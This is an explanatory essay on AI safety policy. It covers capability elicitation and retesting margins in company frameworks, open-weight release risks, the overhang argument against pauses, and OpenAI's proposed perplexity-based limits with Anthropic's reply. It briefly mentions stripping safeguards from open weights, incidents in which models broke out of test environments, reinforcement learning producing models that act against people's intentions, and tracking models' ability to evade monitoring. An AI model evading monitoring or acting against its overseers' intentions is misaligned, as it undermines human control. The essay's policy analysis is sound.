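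Testers can reduce such errors by fine-tuning the model for the task, allowing it far more tokens than most users would pay for, and switching off its safety filters. Much of this requires the developer's cooperation. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the 2024 model of that name, says that British government testers apparently had shallow access to the model, while Google DeepMind lets outside testers turn filters down or off. It warns that users with more time and later methods may find dangerous capabilities that testers with shallow access miss.

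The companies' first frameworks included retesting rules of this kind. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Its tests were meant to give warning with a sixfold buffer. After a fourfold increase, a factor of 1.5 would remain, just enough to cover three months of progress if tools improved fivefold a year. In its framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's draft of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's version of October 2024 lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

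Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities the tests missed and for improvements after the assessment, but each company chooses its size. A flexible margin can reflect how uncertain a particular test is, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed number, and a company in a hurry can choose a small one.

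### Weights that nobody can recall

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to a newly discovered danger by blocking certain requests, suspending customers or withdrawing the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, remove the safeguards by further training, and add any tools invented later. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to allow for improvements over the model's whole useful life.

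If tools improve fivefold a year for three years, the margin is 5³, or 125. That probably overstates the danger from a single model, because the gains from better tools may run out and newer models will overtake it. After three years, an attacker might get little from the old model that isn't easier to get elsewhere, and defenders may have fixed the flaws it could exploit. For this reason, some people judge an open release by how much it adds to what is already available. That works for a single release, but a series of releases that each add little can together make a large change.

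Open weights also help people find latent capabilities sooner. Many experiments on whether training reveals existing abilities or creates new ones used open-weight models, because outsiders could retrain them and compare copies from different stages of training. Defenders can run the models too. But these benefits don't require immediate release. A developer could offer restricted access first, give outsiders a year to look for dangerous uses, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

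Withdrawing access also has limits. It doesn't undo a working exploit that someone has already made with the model, and thieves may steal the weights. As Alpaca showed, others can also train a cheap model on a stronger model's answers. The developer keeps some control while the weights stay secure, which can justify a smaller margin, but the developer still needs one.

### The overhang argument against pauses

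In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei opposes a complete pause. One common argument against pauses is that they build up an overhang. It has three premises:

1. During a pause, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods.
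2. When the pause ends, developers put the whole stock to use at once.
3. A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress in smaller steps.

How large the jump could be depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose effective computation normally grows tenfold a year, and developers stop training new models for two years:

| Growth of chips and methods during the pause | Jump when training resumes | Years of normal progress arriving at once | Lasting delay |
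|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as before | 100-fold | 2 | None |
| Threefold a year | 9-fold | About 1 | About 1 year |
| None | None | 0 | 2 years |

In the first case, the world gets two years to prepare before progress catches up completely, while in the last, the delay is lasting and there is no overhang. Most real pauses would probably fall in between, because developers would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models but would still need some to run finished models, so production wouldn't stop.

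Methods are harder to hold back than chips. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above that size would not have affected those models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, which would also slow the search for methods. The overhang argument is therefore weaker against Lifland's proposal than against a ban on large training runs alone.

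Developers may not be able to use the whole stock at once. A large training run takes months, and models trained at a new scale tend to bring new problems. AlexNet came three years after graphics cards were powerful enough to train it. Governments could also require developers to resume in steps, with tests after each one. But companies that had waited two years would be in a hurry, and they would now have AI agents to help them.

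A jump is dangerous mainly because developers can't learn from the models in between. Anthropic learned from the break-ins of 2026, which did limited damage, that its test environments could have open internet connections. If developers skipped several steps, they might first discover such a mistake with a far more capable model. But they could also use the pause to fix their test environments, improve their monitoring and patch old software, none of which requires a new model. If this left them better prepared, a jump could be safer than steady progress without that preparation.

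Lifland thinks it would take many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants an international agreement, and would resume development as slowly as possible if talks failed. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so great. These disagreements about rivals and about how long safety research will take matter more than the overhang. The overhang is a good reason to limit chips and research during a pause and to end the pause gradually, but it isn't a strong enough reason to rule out pausing.

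It is also a minor concern for short delays. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by six weeks. At tenfold growth a year, six weeks of progress amounts to a factor of only 1.3.

### What a halt to training leaves free

A related argument is that a halt to training or to new data centres would affect only part of what makes AI capable. Developers and users could still write better scaffolds, prompts and instructions for particular jobs, and build software that checks answers and interfaces that are easier for agents to use. Most of these are text files or short programs, so they would be hard for inspectors to find and even harder to ban.

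Software that checks answers is one later improvement that can matter a lot. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts and a program can reliably recognise a right answer, two attempts raise the success rate to 75% and ten raise it to 99.9%. Because the model can stop after its first success, allowing two attempts takes only 1.5 on average. Many jobs have no such checker yet, and people could build some of the missing checkers during a halt without training any models.

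The gains may be smaller than this suggests. The easiest improvements tend to come first, and METR found that two commercial coding tools did not do detectably better than its own simple scaffolds. Searching for better scaffolds also takes a lot of computation, which a limit on data centres would make more expensive. Some methods, such as large teams of agents, may work well only with models that don't exist yet.

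During such a halt, people would learn more about what finished models can do, which would leave less latent capability to surprise them. But most of the new scaffolds and checkers would also work with the next model, so they would add to the jump in capability when training resumed.

### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different basis for limits, which is how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Researchers test it on text it hasn't seen and calculate its *loss*:

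$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss would be 0.92, and at 50% it would be 0.69. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Lower is better for both.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most other techniques make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

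A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

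Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and tests on a common scale of difficulty, so it can rate a model that has been run on only some of the tests (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

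| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

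Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also replied that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). This is the first premise of the overhang argument.

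Alongside loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These measures cover much more of the danger, but the capability score again depends on elicitation, so testers with a poor scaffold will get a score that is too low.

Loss doesn't have that problem, because testers need no skill at prompting to measure it and a model's loss stays the same whatever scaffold people later put around it. It would make a useful early warning that a new model may have abilities nobody has drawn out. But companies measure loss on different texts and divide text into tokens in different ways, so a common limit would require a common test. No one knows which dangerous abilities will appear at a given loss, either. Even if Pachocki is right that later techniques mostly harness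 what pre-training provides, a limit on loss has to allow for how much they will harness. That allowance would have had to cover 22 points between the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and that of o3 in April 2025.
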